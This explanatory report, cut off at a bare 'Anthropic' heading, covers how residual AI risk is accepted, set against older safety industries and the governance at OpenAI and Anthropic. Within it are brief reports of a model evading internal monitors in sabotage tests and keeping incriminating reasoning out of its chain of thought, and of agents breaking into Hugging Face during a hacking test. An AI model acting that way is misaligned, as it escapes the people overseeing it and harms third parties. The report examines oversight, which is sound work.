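# How safety review boards accept residual risk, and how far developers' own assessments can be trusted

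## What residual risk is and who is asked to accept it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Safeguards almost never remove all risk from something that can do serious harm, so a person with authority has to decide whether to accept what remains. The evidence for that decision usually comes from the company that wants to release the product. Builders of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have worked this way for decades. Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have set up similar procedures.

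OpenAI made such a decision in September 2026 about its model GPT-6 Astra. In August, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to break into a widely used web browser without expert guidance. Astra found previously unknown flaws and built a working attack in 29 hours. That attack worked on a version lacking some standard protections, so the testers asked for one against the official release, which took Astra another 12 hours.

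OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it added protections. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, set up monitors that can stop a suspicious task, and limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It then judged that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model on 3 September.

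Some risk remained, and OpenAI described part of it. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test left out the released product's additional filters. Four private firms that attacked the full set of safeguards found no bypass serious enough to meet the severity criteria. The monitor that looks for unauthorised actions may miss some, and harm can occur before it steps in.

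Besides approving or blocking a release, a developer can limit who gets a model or what it will do. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, for defensive security work. In June it released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with blocks on high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners with the relevant blocks lifted. A decision about residual risk therefore covers a model together with its safeguards and users, and a change in any of them can change the decision.

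### The terms

A hazard is anything capable of causing harm, such as Astra's ability to write attacks on well-defended software. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this meaning from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, rather than using the broader one in ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include good outcomes. The narrower meaning suits decisions about releasing a dangerous product, because it keeps a company's hoped-for commercial gains out of the measurement of harm.

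One scenario OpenAI analysed for Astra is a "wormable" exploit, an attack that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The hazard exists once the model can write one. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk. Refusals and access limits make it less likely that an attacker obtains the exploit, and fast detection may limit the damage. The residual risk is the probability and damage that remain after these safeguards.

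Risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by someone with authority, to go ahead despite the residual risk. According to slides from NDIA, the US defence industry association, the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate acceptance authority is willing to accept without additional mitigation. On this definition, whether a risk is acceptable depends heavily on who that official is and what they know.

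The same edition of the standard dropped the term "residual risk" in response to a Pentagon policy on when officials must accept risks. It uses "event risk" for the risk of a particular configuration during a particular event, such as a test flight or first use in the field. The same idea applies to AI. OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as at release, since a model can do damage before any customer uses it. Earlier in 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate controls for research, internal use and public release, and each of those stages leaves some risk for someone to accept.

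### How large, how sure, and whether it is worth it

A verdict such as "low risk" combines an estimate of the size of the risk with a degree of confidence in that estimate, and often with a judgment about whether the benefits outweigh the risk. Each needs different evidence, and a reviewer who hears only the verdict can't tell which has changed.

Anthropic's ratings show how the size of a risk can get mixed with confidence in the estimate. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to increased uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Raising the rating is a cautious response to doubt, but a reader who saw only the new rating would probably conclude that Anthropic had measured a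 more dangerous model.

OpenAI estimates that Astra misbehaves less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this estimate deserves less confidence than the earlier model's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers asked Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that it told the model to evade monitoring in most of these tests, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. The drop in flags is probably a real improvement, but to the extent that the flags depend on reading the model's reasoning,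 it is weaker evidence than the same drop would have been for an older model.

OpenAI treats the results of ability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out abilities that the tests missed. More testing can raise this estimate, but it can't show that the model has no undiscovered abilities.

Test results can't settle whether a risk is worth taking, because that is a question about values. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses the question openly. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing its models' risk to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did. The current version calls for Risk Reports, published assessments of the catastrophic risk from its models that include the company's reasoning on whether benefits to the world justify that risk. Anthropic defends the change by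 arguing that a careful developer that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones.

According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's reviewers weigh the model's abilities, the associated risks, the safeguards, and the baseline risk from other developers' models. Benefits are not on that list, but they still influence how much protection OpenAI chooses, since every safeguard has drawbacks. Astra's new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and OpenAI warns users that its checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

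### Who reviews and who signs

Being able to estimate a risk does not give technical experts any special right to decide that other people should bear it. In military practice, a specific official must make that decision. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety*, the edition before 882E, requires a programme to report its residual mishap risk to the appropriate authority and obtain that authority's acceptance. The person who signs is the risk owner and is accountable for the decision.

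The later edition requires a representative of the equipment's users to formally concur before anyone accepts a risk in the "Serious" or "High" class, as reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*. Frontier AI has no close counterpart to this rule. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the model, and no representative formally agrees to the risk on their behalf.

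Before the risk owner decides, one or more review bodies may judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. They come in four kinds:

- An internal advisory group consists of the company's own people. OpenAI's is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company who examine the safeguards and recommend whether to deploy.
- A board committee watches management on behalf of the company's directors. At OpenAI this is the Safety and Security Committee.
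- Outside reviewers do not work for the developer. Astra's included SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the security company Irregular, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no regulation to enforce.
- A regulator has legal powers over the company. In the European Union the AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives developers' safety reports under the AI Act.

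These bodies can disagree, and their powers differ a good deal between companies. Most of them advise or oversee, and someone else signs off on the risk. SAG's recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership for the final decision, so the risk owner for Astra was the management of the company that sells it. The outside reviewers ran tests, but according to the system card, OpenAI's leadership found the safeguards sufficient, on SAG's recommendation.

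### Why the developer writes the first estimate

SAG starts from the Safeguards Report, a self-assessment that OpenAI's own staff compile. The report should list the ways severe harm could come about, match each to the relevant safeguards, give evidence of how well those safeguards work, note the limits of that evidence, and assess the residual risk.

Even where there is a regulator, the developer may still be the first to judge whether a risk is acceptable. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. A developer that signs the code identifies the serious risks from its model, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and repeats the process. The developer carries out these steps itself and reports what it did to the AI Office.

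One reason is timing, since a developer has to know whether a model is dangerous while still building it, when nobody else has a copy. The developer also has the staff. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the European code urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and warned that the unit would struggle to attract the talent it needs through ordinary government hiring.

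Access matters most for checking the result. OpenAI's internal testers could read Astra's chain of thought and the safeguards' internal rules, neither of which outside users can see. One measured part of their automated attacks on the safeguards used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on A100 chips, a processor common in AI work. The UK institute had limited time with the model and could not complete its tests of how well monitors would work when Astra acts as an agent, taking many steps on its own. The institute relied on summaries of the model's reasoning, which were missing in up to 80 percent of cases on long simulated cyberattacks.

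The public sees even less. The system card contains a summary of the Safeguards Report, and OpenAI withholds details that could help attackers. Withholding them is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from redoing the calculation.

A developer's self-assessment can still be honest. OpenAI volunteered the finding that Astra had become harder to monitor, even though this weakened its case for release. But every later reviewer, inside or outside the company, starts from an account by a developer that chose the scenarios, ran most of the tests and has a product waiting for release.

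### Where the practice comes from

Formal arguments for safety go back at least to 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives that year for the first formal use of the safety case in the British nuclear industry. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Medical device makers have their own risk management standard, ISO 14971. In the US military, slides from NDIA (2005) break MIL-STD-882D, published in February 2000, into eight actions. They begin with writing down a safety strategy and identifying hazards. The seventh is "Formally Accept Residual Risks", and the eighth is tracking hazards and mishaps, so the work continues after an official accepts the risk.

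AI companies started late but moved quickly. Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's, and traces the frameworks' influence on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The frameworks are still changing. Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions by July 2026, five of them since February, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August while it was still deciding about Astra.

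The older methods do not fully carry over to AI. A safety engineer normally starts from a product's intended use and works out what could go wrong in that use and in foreseeable misuse. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this is hard for a frontier model, whose abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect. Feakins and colleagues think researchers who write safety cases for AI have also borrowed selectively, concentrating on the moment of deployment, while established industries build the argument from the start of design until the system goes out of service. OpenAI's controls on Astra during training partly address that criticism, though the company tightened many of them only after the Hugging Face break-in.

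Across these fields the work falls into much the same steps, here in the order in which a reviewer meets them:

1. Set an acceptance limit, the level of residual risk above which the answer should be no.
2. Settle who decides, and who can overrule them.
3. Check the developer's case that the product falls below the limit.
4. Allow for bias in the developer's estimate.
5. Get a review from someone the developer does not control.
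6. Decide, and record the decision with its reasons and conditions.
7. Reopen the decision when new evidence arrives. MIL-STD-882E requires officials to accept a risk afresh if mishap reports or experience in use show that it is higher or lower than they had thought.

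## Setting the limit on remaining risk

An acceptance limit is most useful when it is written down before the evidence arrives. Reviewers who start with a finished product and a launch date can easily accept whatever risk remains. Older industries state many of their limits as frequencies, such as deaths per year or failures per flight hour. AI companies mostly describe their limits in words and have changed the wording several times.

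### How older industries set limits

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks to individuals into three bands. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and inspectors will not usually ask for more protection. Between those levels, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

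An English court defined the test in 1949, in a case about a miner killed when a roadway collapsed. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and may stop reducing the risk only when these are grossly out of proportion to it. The test deliberately favours safety, so an operator must sometimes pay for a measure that costs more than its benefit is worth. Even an operator well below the upper limit must add any protection that is cheap for what it achieves.

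Accidents that kill many people at once have a separate limit. The HSE regards the risk as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It wrote this limit for a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical works next to a housing estate.

Nuclear regulators use similar bands. Ziosi and colleagues cite British guidance that treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. They also cite US aviation guidance from 1988, under which a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

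Aviation regulators derived the limit of one in a billion per flight hour from accident records. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that a design has about 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and divided that rate equally among them. The figure of 100 was arbitrary, but the accident rates came from experience. The limit applies to each type of failure, so an aircraft that meets it everywhere can still have a total risk about 100 times the limit.

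No single numerical limit on risk applies to all medical devices. ISO 14971, the industry's risk management standard, requires each manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. If a residual risk does not meet those criteria and no further safeguard is practicable, the manufacturer may argue, with evidence, that the device's medical benefits outweigh the risk. The manufacturer must also weigh all the residual risks together against the benefits and tell users about any significant ones. Weighing risk against benefit is easier to defend for medical devices than in most fields because the patient who bears the risk is usually the one the device is meant to help.

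### The wording AI companies use

AI companies put numbers on how bad a harm must be before their policies apply, but not on how often it may happen. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The HSE's criterion uses almost the same number of deaths but also includes a frequency. OpenAI instead requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

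OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimised" means in practice. For each way that severe harm could happen, OpenAI's staff choose safeguards, decide how to measure them, and set an "efficacy threshold" that each must reach. The framework gives no values for these thresholds and no rule for combining the results into a limit on the whole risk. The newsletter ailabwatch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards didn't specify the level of assurance, and concluded that the framework wasn't much of a commitment. The complaint is fair, because two reviewers could disagree by a factor of 100 about the remaining risk and both call it sufficiently minimised.

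Capability thresholds determine when a company should add safeguards, but not how much risk may remain afterwards. Ziosi and colleagues describe them as a proxy for risk that often neglects outside conditions, such as who is likely to attack. Safeguards then become harder to justify and calibrate because they aren't tied to a particular accident or attack.

Anthropic (2026) says its Risk Reports quantify risk across its deployed models, but it gives the headline ratings in words. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For Mythos Preview, Anthropic again rated the overall risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. It raised the misalignment rating to "low" in August 2026, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very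 low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was inclined to say "medium", but doubted that anyone has a strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium". Without definitions, neither he nor Anthropic can show that the other's rating is wrong.

No rating on this scale automatically stops a release. The closest thing to an acceptance limit in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the risk-benefit determination in its Risk Reports. This looks similar to the medical device standard, ISO 14971, but that standard counts benefits to health, whereas Anthropic also counts the good it expects to do by staying at the frontier. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report gave about four pages to those benefits, including work to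 make safety practices practical and to inform the world about AI. The overall risk assessment and the risk-benefit determination together took less than a page. The people who would die in a catastrophe may not be the ones who benefit, and they have no way to refuse the risk.

### The acceptance step in the European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats deciding whether a risk is acceptable as a separate step, but it sets no numerical limit. For each serious risk, a developer that signs the code defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The developer then explains how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may weaken.

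OpenAI's version shows how much discretion this leaves. The top of its three cyberattack tiers repeats the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework almost word for word. OpenAI commits to withholding a model if the residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but does not define those levels. Its example of a safety margin is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when tests cannot rule that out. This is a real margin, but it applies to the model's capability, not to the risk left after safeguards.

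The more useful part is OpenAI's written record of why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. Requiring a developer to name those conditions in advance lets a later reviewer check whether any of them have occurred.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a company wants to release a model that could help someone build a weapon able to kill 50 or more people, and that:

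- people make 50 serious attempts a year to use the model for this purpose;
- 2 percent of those attempts get past the safeguards;
- 1 percent of the attempts that get past then succeed in causing a catastrophe.

The expected number of catastrophes is 50 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or one per century. The HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 is 0.0002 a year, so the model's risk is 50 times the limit. To meet the limit with the other two figures unchanged, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards must fall from 0.02 to 0.0002 ÷ (50 × 0.01) = 0.0004, or one attempt in 2,500. The developer's safety case should address whether any test can show a rate that low.

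A reviewer who judges risk in words rather than numbers might well accept safeguards that stop 98 percent of attacks, because they sound strong. Calculating the risk shows other ways to reduce it. Limiting access so that only a tenth as many attackers can try would help as much as cutting the bypass rate tenfold, and stronger checks on people who buy dangerous materials would also help.

The HSE's limit does not automatically apply to models, because the HSE had in mind a fixed site with known neighbours, and a model has users all over the world. The limit also covers any accident that kills at least 50 people, and an engineered disease could kill far more, which is a reason to demand a lower frequency. However, a regulator might tolerate more risk from a technology with very large benefits.

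### Should the limit be a number?

Several researchers have proposed numerical limits for AI. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, discusses limits on risk itself. Such a limit might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. In 2025 Siméon Campos and colleagues proposed a framework that draws on practice in nuclear power and aviation. A company first states the risk it will tolerate, preferably as a probability and a severity. It then works out how strong its safeguards must be if a model reaches a certain level of ability. The 0.04 percent in the invented example is a safeguard requirement of this kind.

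The best argument for a numerical limit is that an estimate can clearly exceed it. A company that commits to 1 in 5,000 and then estimates 1 in 100 has to reduce the risk, change the limit publicly, or explain why it is going ahead anyway. If it had committed only to "low" risk, it could usually call the result low. Numbers also make companies comparable and let a reviewer ask which input affects the estimate most.

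But nobody has accident records for AI like those aviation regulators had. No AI model has caused a catastrophe of this kind, so people have to estimate the chance of one by judgment. Anthropic (2026), explaining its rewrite of the policy, described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models had arrived by the time the trial ended. If a company can't tell whether its model has crossed a capability threshold, it won't be able to estimate the chance of a successful attack to within a factor of ten.

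Attackers also adapt. A valve fails at a fairly steady rate, but a bypass rate of 0.04 percent could become 50 percent overnight once someone publishes a working trick. And a developer who wants approval can choose the inputs. If the invented example assumes 10 attempts instead of 50, and a 0.1 percent chance of success after a bypass instead of 1 percent, the original safeguards meet the limit exactly, because 10 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.0002. If it assumes 500 attempts and a 10 percent chance of success, the safeguards may let through no more than 0.0004 percent of attempts. The allowed bypass rate differs 5,000-fold between these two sets of guesses, and someone could defend either.

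That range is the strongest objection to a numerical pass mark. It is a weaker objection to publishing the numbers, because a rating of "low" is just as uncertain, but readers can't see it. Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies define limits on risk, use them to set capability thresholds, and for now base most decisions on those thresholds. They consider regulators the most legitimate party to set the risk limits. Ziosi and colleagues mention other proposals to consult the public or panels of affected groups. They also describe methods from climate planning that test a decision against many possible futures. For a model release, this would mean reporting how much of the plausible range of risk estimates meets the limit.

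At present, a numerical limit is more useful as a declared target, with its inputs disclosed, than as an automatic test. Adding the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test would help because it checks whether a cheap safeguard is missing, which a reviewer can often judge without knowing the total risk.

### Absolute and marginal risk

All the calculations so far concern absolute risk, the whole risk that a model poses. Marginal risk is what one developer's model adds to the risk from models that already exist. Suppose a rival in the invented example releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. Most of the 50 attackers could use the rival's model, so the careful developer's model adds little risk, even though the total risk has gone up. The careful developer's release could therefore meet a limit on marginal risk but exceed a limit on absolute risk.

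Under section 4.3 of its framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

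Anthropic, by contrast, promises to say when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk competitors already cause. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, approval must come from above management.

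Anthropic also makes three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. In these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
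- If all competitors at that level can make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The reasoning behind these clauses is that the public faces the sum of all developers' risks, so a careful developer that stops alone may make nobody safer and lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to plan for. The argument is valid if other developers would quickly fill the gap and the careful developer makes the field safer by staying. Both claims are hard to test, and the company that relies on them profits if they are true.

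Critics of OpenAI's clause predicted a race to the bottom, in which each company cites the others as a reason to do less. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), Goldman and Kahn quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, who thought the race was already speeding up. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus told them that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions.

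OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, but they could still allow it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rival's safeguards let through 10 percent of attempts. A developer that relaxed its own rate from 2 percent to 8 percent would still be more protective than the rival, but its absolute risk would be 50 × 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.04 catastrophes a year, 200 times the HSE's limit. The condition about overall risk might stop the change, but OpenAI gives no figure for "meaningfully" and makes the assessment itself. A third company could then compare itself with the worst performer in the same way.

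European transport regulators also judge new systems by comparison. Under the French principle GAMAB ("overall at least as good"), a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. GAMAB compares new systems with good practice, whereas OpenAI's clause compares the company with a developer whose safeguards have fallen short.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of limit. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the baselines companies use include human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. They warn that total risk can rise without anyone noticing when the baseline keeps moving. Some capability thresholds avoid this problem by fixing the baseline at a past date. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures help with novel weapons against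 a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

A limit on each company doesn't cap the industry's total risk either. If each of the 12 companies with safety frameworks exactly met a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, their combined risk would be about 1 in 417. Only a body with authority over all of them could divide up an industry-wide allowance, as aviation regulators divided theirs among the 100 failure types. GovAI's analysts accept that the collective action problem is real and conclude that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

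### Limits that move

A company that sets its own limit can also change it, and may have good reason to, since early thresholds were guesses about models that did not yet exist. A change is more suspicious if it loosens the limit, if a model was already close to the limit, or if the company didn't explain what the old wording would have required.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, allowed a model's release only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version dropped the labels "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had played no part in its practical work. It replaced the limit on risk after safeguards with a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" that risk. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a potential source of severe harm and left it to its usage rules. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US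 nonprofit, told Goldman and Kahn that she worried about companies changing their standards just as their models approached particular risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic made its largest change to the policy in February 2026 with Version 3.0, which removed this commitment. Anthropic had also planned to require itself to protect models at higher capability levels against theft by state-level attackers. Version 3.0 made this a recommendation for the whole industry.

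The pledge always allowed exceptions, which GovAI's analysts traced through its versions. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast".

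Anthropic removed the pledge partly because it considered it infeasible. Citing a study by the research organisation RAND, it argued that a company can't currently defend a model against the most capable state attackers on its own. The old wording also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. GovAI's analysts at first reacted badly to the change, and still think it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risk more likely. But they came to prefer an honest statement to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept, and noted that the change lowered none of its existing protections. Mowshowitz was more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

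The new policy is probably a better description of what Anthropic will do, but the old one still misled people who took it literally. The practical loss is that Anthropic no longer commits to stopping at any level of risk if other developers continue.

Three months later, in May 2026, Anthropic made a smaller but harder to defend change to the novel weapons threshold. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to produce novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic narrowed it to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The threshold is now met if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic said the change was meant to match the threshold more closely to the threat it was concerned about. The new definition may well be better, since the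 need for such specialists could be the main obstacle to making a weapon on the scale of COVID-19.

The timing of the change in threshold counts against it. According to The Next Web, the August Risk Report found that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift (added ability) to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. They would probably have met the threshold under its old wording. On thezvi, Mowshowitz objected that the new definition ignores other ways a model might help, and that the bar for loosening a rule in response to a pending event should be much higher. He also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had so far made what seemed to be good decisions about which models to release. He said the companies treat their thresholds as guidance and that readers should too.

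Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research more than once since February. The July version settled a disputed case by specifying that steady progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it conceded has been difficult to define.

OpenAI had the opposite problem, a threshold without a standard. Its 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on 18 August 2026. Astra's release was then 16 days away, and the people writing the standard knew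 that Astra might have to meet it.

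## Who decides at AI companies, and who can overrule them

The people who decide whether a model meets a company's limit usually have a large say in setting it. At OpenAI the chief executive has the final word on both. At Anthropic the chief executive and one other official approve each risk assessment and propose changes to the policy, though the board has to approve those changes. Who interprets a limit matters a great deal when it is written in words like "sufficiently minimize".

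Every large developer has put some kind of safety body near this decision, with a title such as "advisory group", "council" or "trust". The titles are a poor guide to how much power each body has. Five tests of independence work better:

- **Who appoints the members?** Someone who owes the post to the chief executive will find it harder to refuse the chief executive.
- **Who can remove them?** A right to object is worth little if it can cost the objector the post.
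- **What do they see?** A body that gets only a summary can check only the summary.
- **Can they stop a release?** Many bodies can only advise, or review a decision afterwards.
- **Can they publish?** A body that can't stop a release may still have influence if it can tell the public that it disagreed.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's governing document is still the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. Staff send the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) one report on a new model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. SAG itself decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, approves the company's accounts of how each severe harm could come about, and can bring in independent experts.

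At OpenAI, the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates accepts any residual risk and makes the final decision on a release. OpenAI calls this person "OpenAI Leadership". Leadership can decide without the participation of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so that SAG cannot "filibuster" a release by withholding its advice. Leadership also appoints SAG's members for one-year terms, can decline to reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who settles any question on which SAG needs a final answer.

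SAG's influence comes mainly from the record it leaves. OpenAI promises to document SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, with limits on very sensitive information. A chief executive who overrode SAG would probably have to explain the decision to staff. The public might never learn of the override, because OpenAI promises to publish its own reasons for a release but has not promised to publish SAG's advice.

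OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is more independent. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. When the committee took on its present role in September 2024, OpenAI said that the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general set terms for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring. Those terms let the committee require safeguards, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own standard would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

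On paper this is a strong power, but the committee may lack the information it needs to use it. It has a right to ask for reports but no guarantee of seeing every SAG recommendation before leadership acts on it. Outsiders also cannot tell how often the committee has used its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

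OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, but the new version had not appeared by early December. In the meantime, OpenAI has published parts of a new procedure. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before certain frontier training runs continue, and said that a framework to codify these practices was still in progress. By then Astra was already on sale, and OpenAI had approved it under the old rules.

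Under the new procedure OpenAI described in November, a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. But OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, whereas the 2025 framework has SAG review each covered deployment. The looser wording may just mean that routine steps don't need senior attention, since there are now many more of them. OpenAI should say which steps do need it, because otherwise the people running a project can choose when to involve SAG.

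SAG also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, and SAG's formal powers would be the same either way.

### Anthropic

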